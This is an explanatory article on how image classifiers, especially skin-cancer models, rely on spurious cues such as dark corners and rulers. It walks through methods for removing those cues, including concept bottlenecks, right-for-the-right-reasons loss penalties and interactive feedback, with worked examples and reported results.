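# Editing the concepts a model relies on: removing spurious cues and testing whether a model is right for the right reasons

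## What does it mean for a model to be right for the right reasons?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "melanoma" or "benign". Developers fit it to thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing its rules by hand. Fitting strengthens any pattern that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the disease. A classifier is right for the right reasons when its answers are correct and depend on features that matter to the task. Some classifiers base their answers on properties that people can name, so a doctor who finds an irrelevant one can make the model stop using it. Much of the evidence on such edits comes from medical imaging, and a good part of that from skin cancer.

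Dermatologists photograph suspicious moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that can leave the corners of the picture dark. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that in a widely used public collection, dark corners are much more common in melanoma pictures than in benign ones. A model trained on this collection tends to predict melanoma when the corners are dark, even though the instrument causes the darkness. Dark corners are therefore a spurious cue (also called a "shortcut" or "confounder"), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. Black frames and rulers are other examples. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports that frames tend to accompany malignant lesions and ruler marks benign ones. It lists frames in 26.05% of the pictures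 in one class and 5.20% in the other.

### How much a classifier can do without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) measured how well a classifier can perform using cues outside the lesion. They took 2,594 pictures from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection of skin images, and removed the medical information in steps. They first blacked out the inside of the lesion, leaving its outline visible, and then hid the outline as well under a black rectangle. Finally, they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299-by-299 picture, about 70% of the area, so that its size no longer indicated the size of the lesion. At each step, they trained a network on the altered pictures and tested it on others altered in the same way.

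They measured performance by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. With 100 melanomas and 100 benign lesions, an AUC of 71% means the model scores the melanoma higher in about 7,100 of the 10,000 possible pairs.

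*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) reports an AUC of 86.3% for whole pictures, 77.3% for pictures without the inside of the lesion, and still 71.1% for those with the largest rectangle. When the networks were trained on ISIC pictures and tested on a different collection, a teaching atlas, the AUC fell only from 83.5% to 71.5%. (Yan and colleagues quote the hidden-lesion result as 73%, slightly above the published figures.) Entirely black pictures gave 50%, as expected. In comparison, 157 German dermatologists scored 67% on 100 intact pictures from the same archive, but that was a separate test, so the comparison is loose.

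The networks in this experiment never saw a lesion in training, so they could learn only from the surroundings. Their scores prove that the collection contains usable cues outside the lesion, but not that a classifier trained on whole pictures uses them. Testing that requires classifiers trained on whole pictures. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* tested such classifiers by inserting frames or ruler marks into every test picture and scoring them again. The F1 score, which combines the share of cancer predictions that are correct with the share of cancers found, dropped by 12.7% for the least affected network and by 56.62% for the most affected. The lesions were unchanged, so the inserted objects caused the drop.

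### Why test accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually split one set of images at random into a training set and a test set. Any cue that correlates with melanoma in the training set then also correlates with it in the test set, so using the cue raises a model's test score.

Suppose a test set has 500 images of melanomas and 500 of benign moles, and dark corners appear in 80% of the melanoma images and 20% of the benign ones. A rule that labels an image as melanoma whenever it has dark corners gets 400 melanomas and 400 benign moles right, an accuracy of 80%, without using any information about the skin. If the proportions were swapped, as might happen in a hospital with other equipment, the same rule would get 200 of the 1,000 images right.

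In a shifted test set, the link between the spurious cue and the label is broken or reversed, as in the swapped version. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and cue it handles worst. In the original set, overall accuracy is 80%, but worst-group accuracy is zero because the rule misses all 100 melanomas without dark corners.

Real networks behave in much the same way when the cue is strong enough. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), whose paper *Right for the Right Reasons* is the source of the phrase, placed a small grey square in a corner of each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit during training but was random at test. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% at test. Without the squares, the same network reached 98% in training and 96% at test. Bissoto and Valle's group ran a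 comparable test with skin pictures, amplifying the links between artefacts and malignancy in training and reversing them at test. They report that very high training and validation scores fell to a test AUC of 52.6% for one network and 44.7% for another. Yan and colleagues designed their skin dataset, ConfDerm, in a similar way.

Relying on a spurious cue can raise a model's score on an ordinary test set. Yan and colleagues trained a network on synthetic skin images in which every melanoma, and no benign lesion, came with surgical markings. It scored 100%, and maps of the regions that drove its output showed that it depended heavily on the markings. A model that ignored the markings could at best have equalled that score. With real photographs, such a model would often do worse because it wouldn't use a cue that works on the test set, and Bissoto and colleagues warn that a debiased network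 may well score lower than a biased one for this reason. A drop in accuracy on an ordinary test set after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit was a mistake.

### Concepts, and two ways to intervene on them

To object to a cue, a person needs to see that the model uses it, and concepts provide one way to do so. A concept is a property of the input that people can name, such as "dark corners" or "streaks", and a concept-based model expresses its decisions wholly or partly through concepts. The strictest version is the concept bottleneck model, which first scores a list of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g turns the input picture x into concept scores and f turns those scores into a label. Training requires pictures annotated with every concept and the diagnosis,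 but at test time the model needs only the picture.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes how this design helps a clinician in melanoma detection. She can check g by looking at whether the picture really shows streaks, and separately check f by looking at whether streaks raise the predicted probability of melanoma, as they should.

Suppose a bottleneck model has three concepts. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and f multiplies the scores by fixed weights, adds the products and subtracts 2.0. If the total is above zero, the model predicts melanoma. The numbers below are invented for a patient who has a harmless mole and whose photograph has dark corners.

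| Concept | Weight | Patient's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment network | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Streaks | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Dark corners | 2.5 | 0.95 | 2.375 |

The contributions add up to 2.925, and nearly all of that comes from the corners. After the subtraction, 0.925 remains, which the standard logistic formula converts into a 72% probability of melanoma.

A person can respond by correcting the predicted value of a concept for a single case. In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist notices that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artefact in the x-ray. She sets that score to its true value, and f recomputes the grade. Such corrections repair errors in g, but here g has made no error. The corners really are dark, so the true value is 1, and correcting the score from 0.95 to 1 raises the probability of melanoma to 74%. The doctor can get the right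 answer only by falsely entering that the corners are not dark, which lowers the total to −1.45 and the probability to 19%.

That helps only one patient. Suppose the next patient also has a harmless mole, photographed with dark corners, and the scores are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. The total is 0.75, which gives a probability of 68%, so the model again predicts melanoma because the weight of 2.5 hasn't changed. Someone would have to notice the dark corners and override their score in every such photograph.

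Removal stops the model from using a concept on any case. In the example, this means setting the weight of dark corners to zero, which brings the first patient to 19% and the second to 18% with no false entries. Yan and colleagues let users request this through a single rule table that marks a concept such as "rulers" as irrelevant for the whole dataset. Their measurements suggest why spurious cues call for removal more than correction. The detectors for clinical concepts were right on between 62.5% and 77.5% of test pictures, but those for dark corners, rulers and hair were right on every one, so the model needed a change in how it used these cues rather than in how it detected them.

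Real models can be more complicated than the example in the table. In the bird classifier that Koh and colleagues built, f is a single layer of weights much like the example, but in their knee x-ray model it is a small three-layer network, so no single number captures a concept's influence. Some concept-based models also have a side channel that runs from the picture to the label and bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly change one concept in such a model, since the side channel may carry the same information.

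A bottleneck also does not keep spurious cues out by itself. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of scenery in training and a different kind at test. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the best bottleneck models misclassified 48.2%. That is still a poor result for models that had misclassified only 20 to 24% of the birds in the original photographs. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement over the standard network to many species sharing a concept such as wing colour, so that the concept is not tied to a single background. They would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

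### Three readings of the phrase

Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. The data alone cannot determine which rules meet the second requirement. They show this with tiny coloured pictures that two rules classify equally well, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Their network learned the corner rule every time. Since both rules fit the labels, only a person who knows what the pictures are for would have a reason to prefer one.

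In practice people mean at least three things by the phrase, and a model can satisfy one of them without the others.

On the narrowest reading, the model ignores the cue. If someone lightened the corners and left the mole alone, the output would stay the same. This is a claim about reliance, meaning how far the output depends on a given feature, and an experimenter can test it by changing the feature or using a shifted test set. But it covers only the cues that somebody has thought of. Bissoto and colleagues annotated seven artefacts by hand, including dark corners, hair, rulers and ink, and found that each correlated only modestly with malignancy. They suggest that networks may add up many weak cues or, more probably in their view, rely on differences in equipment or procedure too subtle for people to see. A model that passes a test on dark corners could therefore still depend on which camera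 took the image.

Experts also do not always want a model to ignore a feature. Ross and colleagues cite a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because the patients with asthma in the records had received better care and so had done better. The model should use asthma, but as a sign of higher risk. A feature also does not have to cause an outcome to be useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues note that a model may sensibly use swelling as a sign of knee arthritis, even though swelling does not cause it.

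A looser reading is that the model's explanation looks sensible. A doctor sees "irregular pigment network" and "streaks" listed as the grounds for a melanoma prediction and is satisfied. She has judged plausibility, which is how well the explanation agrees with her idea of what the reasons should be. The list can't show her its fidelity, which is whether the listed concepts drive the output. Koh and colleagues raise this problem for ordinary networks whose concepts researchers recover after training: researchers may establish that the network registers a narrow joint space and still not know whether this affects the grade. Even a bottleneck doesn't guarantee fidelity, because a score can carry information beyond what the concept's name describes. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this problem, known as leakage, as a recognised fault of the design. If the score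 for "streaks" rises whenever the corners are dark, the dark corners still influence the prediction even though the list looks impeccable.

The most demanding reading is that the model reasons as an expert would. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of whether a model's reasoning matches the hierarchical, context-dependent reasoning of clinicians, which a heatmap over the image does not establish. For melanoma, a model can be compared with a seven-point checklist that dermatologists can use. Each visible attribute of the lesion earns a set number of points, and a total above a threshold means melanoma. A bottleneck model with clinical concepts and fixed weights has almost the same form. But dermatologists also ask whether the mole has grown, itches or bleeds, and how old the patient is, which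 a model given only a photograph cannot do.

There is also some evidence that reasoning like an expert does not improve a model's performance on the usual datasets. Bissoto and colleagues gave networks maps of the attributes that dermatologists look for. The networks did worse with these maps alone than with pictures of the surrounding skin in which the lesion was blacked out, and adding the maps to the full picture did not help. The annotations were fairly coarse, which may explain part of this. Ross and colleagues' definition is less strict than requiring a model to imitate an expert, since a rule can conform to medical knowledge even if no dermatologist uses it.

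## How does a person's objection become part of training?

A person who objects to a rule that a model has learned has to supply information that the labels lack. In 2017, Ross and colleagues had people mark the parts of each input that should not matter, then trained the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to those parts. Drucker and Le Cun had used a similar penalty in 1992, but they applied it to all of a network's inputs, which can help the network generalise.

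### The loss, term by term

Training adjusts a network's parameters to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The right-reasons loss needs two things besides the usual ones.

The input gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. In an image, the features are the pixel values. Each slope is the rate at which the model's output changes when that feature changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the predicted probability of melanoma by 0.002, the slope for that pixel is 0.2.

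The annotation mask, A, is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each picture and a column for each feature. A one means the feature should be irrelevant in that picture. For a photograph containing a ruler, the annotator puts ones on the ruler's pixels and zeros elsewhere.

With n counting pictures, k classes and j features, the full loss is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

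The first term, the cross-entropy, is smaller when the model gives the correct class a higher probability. Here yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and pₙₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. Only the correct class contributes to this term, so a picture adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives that class a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01.

The second term is the right-reasons penalty. It multiplies the slope for each feature by the mask, so that only marked features remain, then squares the results and adds them up. λ₁ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the right-answers term. The third term is a standard penalty on large parameters θ, weighted by λ₂.

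Ross and colleagues shrank the slopes of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant slope should be. They used a penalty rather than deleting the marked features because people draw masks imprecisely. Each picture has its own mask, so a feature can matter in one context and not in another. Pictures without annotations get a mask of zeros and contribute only to the other terms of the loss.

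Developers usually choose a number such as λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, which is unreliable when those data contain the same spurious cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Making λ₁ ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a much larger value outweighed the first term so heavily that the model guessed at random.

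### Why the penalty acts on logarithms

The penalty uses the slope of the summed logarithms of the class probabilities. A network's last step, the softmax, turns its class scores into probabilities that always sum to one, so without the logarithms the slope would be zero for every model, including one that relies only on the ruler. The sum of the logarithms can change with the input, so its slope carries information about the model.

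Suppose a model with two classes computes a score z as a weighted sum of the features, and the logistic function converts z into p, the probability of melanoma. For a feature with weight w, the slope of log p with respect to that feature is (1 − p)w, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −pw. The penalty squares their sum, w(1 − 2p).

The slope of p is p(1 − p)w, which is close to zero when the model is confident. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01w, while the slope of the summed log-probabilities is −0.98w. Using logarithms therefore keeps the penalty active on confident predictions. Ross and colleagues chose this form because log-probabilities worked best in their experiments and summing over classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone.

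A model can lower w(1 − 2p) by reducing the weight w, as intended, but also by moving p towards 0.5, which makes all its predictions less confident.

### A worked example with two features

In this example, which uses invented numbers, doctors at a clinic put a ruler beside the moles that worry them. Of 100 melanomas, 80 look asymmetric and 90 have a ruler in the picture. Of 100 benign moles, 20 look asymmetric and 10 have a ruler. Within each diagnosis, the two features are independent. Each feature is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the score is their weighted sum. λ₂ is zero.

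Without a penalty, the best weights are log 4 = 1.39 for asymmetry and log 9 = 2.20 for the ruler. A picture with both features scores 3.58, a 97% probability of melanoma. Its penalised quantity is 2.20 × (1 − 1.946) = −2.08, or 4.32 when squared. A picture with a ruler and no asymmetry scores 0.81, a 69% probability, and its squared quantity is 0.71. Over all 200 pictures, the squared quantity averages 3.38 and the cross-entropy averages 0.25, so even a modest λ₁ changes the best weights.

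The table gives the weights that minimise the loss for four values of λ₁. In the last column, the test set reverses the link between rulers and melanoma, so 10 melanomas and 90 benign moles have a ruler.

| λ₁ | Weight on asymmetry | Weight on ruler | Average cross-entropy | Training accuracy | Accuracy with link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.25 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 90% | 10% |
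| 1 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 80% | 80% |

At λ₁ = 0.1 the ruler's weight has halved, but no predictions have changed because the ruler still outweighs asymmetry whenever the two disagree. By λ₁ = 1 asymmetry has the larger weight, and the model loses ten points of training accuracy but gains seventy on the reversed set. The weight on asymmetry dips and then recovers because of the quirk in the formula. At moderate settings, the model minimizes the total loss partly by becoming less confident in general. The ruler's weight gets close to zero but never reaches it, whereas a person who edits a concept bottleneck by hand can set the weight to exactly zero.

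### What the first experiments found

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on data with known misleading features. When they masked the grey squares in the digit pictures, test accuracy rose from 55% to the level the same network reaches on digits without squares.

A second dataset combined four measurements of iris flowers with 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that the flower's species always matched the diagnosis. Over 350 random splits of its 100 rows, an ordinary network averaged 92% test accuracy, which fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed. Networks trained with a mask over those measurements did almost equally well with and without them.

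The small coloured pictures, whose class can be identified from either the corners or the top row, allowed a finer test. With the corners masked, the network switched from the corner rule to the top-row rule, although it used a mixture of both over a wide range of settings. The switch required about 1,000 annotated pictures, 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated examples.

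Annotations could also reduce the amount of training data needed. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures instead of almost 10,000. Masking the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, so even a fully justified objection can make the remaining task harder. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

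All of this assumes that somebody knows what to mark. For cases where nobody does, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network with an empty mask.
2. For each training picture, mark the features whose slopes are at least some fraction of the largest one, often 67%.
3. Train a new network with those features penalised, add its own strongest features to the mask, and repeat.
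4. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

An expert then inspects the networks and chooses among them. On the coloured pictures, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance, which is correct because no third rule exists. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, but by the last repetition the networks had started to use the grey squares again in some cases.

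This masking method can also miss rules. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes points on a plane where either coordinate alone separates the classes. The first network uses both coordinates at once, so the mask immediately covers both and the next network can't learn another rule. Training two networks together, with a penalty when their gradients point in similar directions, recovered both rules.

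### Objecting while the model learns

An annotator who fills in a mask before training has to foresee the problem. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) instead let a person object during training, through a repeated exchange they named explanatory interactive learning. At each step, the program picks an informative unlabelled case and shows the person its prediction and an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation lists something irrelevant, the person marks that item. The program then retrains and picks another case.

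Teso and Kersting's version converts each objection into counterexamples instead of using gradients. Each counterexample is a copy of the case with the same label but with the marked part changed, either at random or by borrowing that part from another example. For a melanoma photograph with a ruler, the copies would show the same lesion with the ruler altered or replaced. Because this only adds training data, it works with any kind of classifier. It requires a sensible way of altering the marked part, which Ross and colleagues had counted as an advantage of their own method not to need. Teso and Kersting also warn that early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may distract the person, so they suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

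### From pixels to concepts

A mask can only mark regions of an image, such as a ruler at the edge of a photograph. It doesn't work when a person wants a model to ignore a feature that has no separate location, such as an object's colour, because masking the colour would also mask the object.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits in which each number has its own colour during training. A network scored 100% in training but 23% at test, where the colours no longer matched. When it misclassified a zero as a nine, a standard heatmap method highlighted the zero. The network was relying on the digit's colour instead of its shape, and no mask could separate the two because they occupy the same pixels.

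Ross had already tried penalising concepts in a small experiment. The pictures showed white squares, and in training small squares always came on dark backgrounds and large ones on light backgrounds. An ordinary network used both cues and scored about 75% on each of two test sets in which only one cue was valid. Ross first trained a separate network to encode each picture as a few numbers, with size and background kept apart, then trained two classifiers on those numbers with a penalty for having similar gradients. Each classifier was nearly perfect on one test set and at chance on the other, so one had learned to use size and the other background.

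Stammer and colleagues built a larger test, CLEVR-Hans, from computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. In its three-class version, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures, but its colour is random in the test pictures. In the second class, the material of a sphere is a similar cue. The third class has no such cue. Each class has 3,000 training pictures.

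The first part of their model finds the objects in a picture and lists the shape, size, colour, material and position of each. The second predicts the class from that list, much as a concept bottleneck predicts from its scores. A method called integrated gradients explains the prediction by moving in a straight line from an empty list to the actual one and averaging the prediction's slopes along the way. A person gives feedback as a mask over the entries of the list, and training penalises the model where its explanation disagrees with the feedback. The person can rule out a single entry, such as "grey", for all objects in all pictures at once.

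The table shows accuracy on the test pictures. The ordinary network received masks showing which objects mattered, and the concept-based model received the true class rules.

| Model | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, pixel feedback | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Concept-based model | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Concept-based model, concept feedback | 91.3% | 95.0% |

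In the three-class version, pixel feedback moved the heatmaps onto the right objects but barely changed accuracy, while concept feedback raised it by almost ten points. With seven classes, pixel feedback helped slightly more, adding 4.8 points compared with 4.0 for concept feedback. The concept-based model was better in both versions before any feedback, so part of its lead comes from its design.

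A user would also normally provide far less than the true class rules, so the single instruction never to use grey is a fairer test. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, well within the variation between runs. Because the overall figure is an average of the three classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

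Stammer and colleagues simulated the users in all these experiments. They started from an object finder that others had trained on labelled scenes. When they replaced its output with the true list of objects, the corrected model became nearly perfect. How well feedback on concepts works therefore depends on how well the model detects them.

### The gradient describes one point

Ross and colleagues called input gradients "first-order explanations" because a gradient describes the model only very close to one input. A model's output can have zero gradient at every training picture and still change between them.

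Suppose r runs from 0 (no ruler) to 1 (ruler), and a network adds 3r² − 2r³ to its melanoma score. The slope is 6r(1 − r), which is zero at both ends. Every real picture has r at 0 or 1, so the penalty on this feature is always zero, even though adding a ruler raises the score by one point. This can happen in any network with curved responses, but not when the score is a fixed weighted sum, as in the clinic example, because the slope is then the same everywhere. Ross observed something similar when a small network trained under a very strong penalty learned to set its gradients to zero in regions near the edge of the data.

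Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, objected that input gradients also treat the model as finished. They wanted the penalty to reflect how the training data shape the model, so they used influence functions. As *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) explains, these estimate how a model's parameters would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. The calculation needs computationally intensive second derivatives and assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks don't have.

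Shao and colleagues simplified the formula heavily. The full version multiplies three things: the effect of the parameters on a test case, the inverse of a matrix describing the curvature of the loss, and the effect of each input feature on the parameter updates. They dropped the first, since test cases are not available during training, and replaced the matrix with the identity matrix, which has no effect when multiplied. They then multiplied what remained by the ordinary input gradient and penalised the product on marked features.

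In their main test, a network had learned to tell horses from dogs in photographs by using a source tag printed in the corner. The researchers scrambled the tag area in one set of test pictures and everything else in another. In a second task, detecting disease on plant leaves, the background revealed the answer.

| Task and scrambled area | No feedback | Gradient penalty | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
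| Horse or dog, tag scrambled | 71% | 81% | 84% |
| Horse or dog, all but tag scrambled | 74% | 65% | 76% |
| Leaves, background scrambled | 50% | 54% | 62% |
| Leaves, leaf scrambled | 70% | 54% | 51% |

The new penalty worked well on the leaf images. Accuracy rose when only the leaf was intact and fell to chance when only the background was. The horse results are mixed. With everything except the tag scrambled, a network that had stopped using the tag should score about 50%, but the network trained with the influence penalty scored 76%, slightly above the uncorrected network. On the digits with grey squares, the new penalty needed fewer passes through the data, but total training time was 9 minutes against 7.

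The method does not fully answer the objection about locality. One factor in the product is still the input gradient, so the new penalty is also zero in the ruler example. The method's theoretical basis has also weakened. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports that influence estimates predict the effect of retraining poorly in deep networks, partly because an example's influence fades as training continues.

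In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show that a model can still depend on an irrelevant feature after training with a penalty on its gradient for that feature. They trained a small network to classify points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant. The boundary between the classes was vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but curved in between. Forcing the whole function to be very smooth straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a standard family of smooth functions, that a gradient penalty leaves the output dependent on the irrelevant feature unless the smoothing is strong. Strong smoothing can reduce accuracy because it also weakens the model's response to relevant features.

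Their alternative is to change the marked region during training. For each picture, the program searches for the change to that region that most worsens the model's prediction, then trains the model on the altered picture as well. They compared the methods on four image datasets, including one of skin lesions. On the leaf images, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% without feedback, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with the altered pictures.

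The search is less reliable when the marked region is large. In a harder digit test, where half of every picture was misleading, the gradient penalty reached an average accuracy of 72.5%, alterations reached 67.6%, and using both reached 96.9%. Heo and colleagues found that the penalty suppressed the misleading half but also weakened the response to the digit, while a related form of perturbation training did the reverse, which would explain why the combination worked better.

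The 2017 loss is still in use. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) divides the gradients on irrelevant parts by the gradients on all parts, so that a network can't satisfy the penalty by becoming insensitive to every part. But *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that such penalties improve how sensible explanations look more reliably than they change the model's behavior.

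*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) points out that the gradient and influence versions of such penalties both need the spurious cue to be an explicit input to the model. They can therefore target a ruler's pixels or a concept score for "ruler", but not the subtle equipment differences that Bissoto and colleagues suspected in skin photographs, because those differences have no region to mask and no entry in a list of concepts.

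## What happened when skin-cancer classifiers were told to ignore rulers, dark corners and skin tone?

A person can make a model ignore a concept only if it is on the model's list of concepts, so Yan and colleagues first searched a trained skin-cancer classifier for cues it might be using. They then added those cues to a list of clinical concepts and used the right-reasons loss to make the model ignore one of them.

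### Finding the cues

The search uses Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that pushed a network towards a given class. The program looks for groups of similar heatmaps, because a single heatmap is weak evidence of what the network generally relies on. If hundreds of melanoma heatmaps are bright in the corners, the network probably uses something there.

An earlier method, spectral relevance analysis, compared only the heatmaps and so depended heavily on where the bright regions were. Yan and colleagues attached each picture to its heatmap, so that a region's appearance counts as well as its position. They also applied a Fourier transform to each heatmap, which describes it as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and helped separate similar concepts. The program then compresses the results, links each to its nearest neighbours and divides the linked items into clusters.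 A person looks through the clusters, names the ones that show something consistent, such as "rulers", and discards the rest.

They ran this on a ResNet50, a common image network, trained on ISIC pictures from 2019 and 2020. The network's AUC on the ISIC 2020 test set was 86.36%. The clusters showed five cues: dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. Melanoma predictions often relied on dark corners, dark borders, hair or air pockets, and benign predictions on dark borders or rulers. In the synthetic skin images, the search found the surgical markings, which were easy to find and were the only cue confirmed in advance.

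Other networks use rulers in the opposite direction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that a different melanoma classifier used scale bars slightly more for melanoma, and red skin and blue plasters for other lesions. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, also expect rulers to accompany malignancy, because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. The direction seems to depend on the image collection and the network, but an instruction to ignore rulers makes sense in either case.

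### From clusters to concept scores

For each concept, Yan and colleagues collected 70 pictures that show it and 70 that do not. They ran the pictures through the network and fitted a linear classifier, which gave the flat boundary that best separates the two groups in the network's internal features. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. They made 17 vectors, five for the cues from the clusters and 12 for clinical concepts from Derm7pt, a set of 1,011 pictures with expert annotations. The vectors' accuracy stopped improving at about 75 examples. The method needs far less annotation than an ordinary concept bottleneck would need for the 37,648 pictures in the combined ISIC collection.

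The next step turns a picture's internal features into concept scores. Each score is the dot product of the features and a concept vector, divided by the vector's squared length. Suppose a network had only two internal features. If the vector for rulers was (3, 4) and a picture had the features (2, 1), the dot product would be 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, the squared length would be 9 + 16 = 25, and the score would be 0.4. With 17 vectors, each picture becomes a list of 17 scores.

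A logic layer replaces the network's original decision layer and takes only these scores as input. It calculates each concept's importance from the size of the weights leading out of that concept, multiplies each score by that importance, and passes the results through further layers to reach a diagnosis. It can also output the important concepts as a logical rule, which might read "melanoma if dark corners and irregular streaks". Yan and colleagues chose this design because it resembles the checklists that dermatologists use.

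### One rule for every picture

The rule table is an annotation mask with one column per concept instead of one per pixel. To tell the model to ignore rulers, the user fills the "rulers" column with ones and every other column with zeros. For every picture, the right-reasons loss then penalises the slope of the logic layer's output with respect to the ruler score.

Yan and colleagues' published formula leaves out the logarithms. If the outputs were probabilities, the penalty would then be zero, so the outputs must be in another form, such as raw class scores.

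Yan and colleagues also found that the penalty worked better on the slopes than on the logic layer's importance values. When they intervened on the importance values, which are what the printed rule shows, the model still focused on rulers.

### A dataset arranged to mislead

Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm because ordinary test sets can hide the benefit of removing a cue, and because it is hard to measure every spurious cue in a real collection.

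ConfDerm has 3,576 real photographs from the ISIC collections, divided into five subsets with equal numbers of melanomas and benign lesions. In each subset, one artefact appears in every training image of one class. In the dark-borders subset, for example, every benign training image has dark borders and no benign test image does. The dataset's description is less clear about the other images. It uses "random" in one place for all the test images, and in another for benign images described as selected for their borders.

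Researchers still build such datasets because they need cases with known answers. *ICON decomposition* (2026), for example, inserts artificial microscope rings and time stamps into ISIC images. Cues that nobody inserted on purpose can do just as much damage. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which surgical skin markings misled a certified network, reducing the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared from 84.1% to 45.8%.

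### Results by cue

The table gives accuracy over both classes on the ConfDerm test pictures, averaged over five runs, with the spread between runs.

| Cue, and the class that had it in training | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.86% ± 0.81 | 59.40% ± 0.93 | 83.16% ± 2.51 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.13% ± 2.05 | 73.40% ± 1.63 | 75.88% ± 1.39 |
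| Rulers, benign | 77.87% ± 6.25 | 77.93% ± 5.31 | 80.38% ± 6.80 |
| Hair, benign | 64.33% ± 2.11 | 64.25% ± 2.74 | 74.91% ± 1.52 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.58% ± 0.68 | 60.44% ± 0.95 | 62.17% ± 0.60 |

Converting features into concept scores made little difference by itself. Adding the logic layer and the rule raised average accuracy in all five subsets. The gains were large for dark corners and hair, but the 2.5-point gain for rulers was well within the spread between runs.

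For dark corners, accuracy on melanomas alone rose from 23.48% to 84.95%. Because the two classes are equally large, this and the average accuracies imply that accuracy on benign lesions fell from about 98% to 81%, though the estimate is approximate because the class figures and the averages may come from different runs. In a test with 100 melanomas and 100 benign lesions, the original network would miss 77 melanomas and raise 2 false alarms, while the corrected one would miss 15 and raise 19. Most clinics would accept 17 more false alarms in exchange for 62 fewer missed melanomas, but the headline improvement doesn't show the added false alarms.

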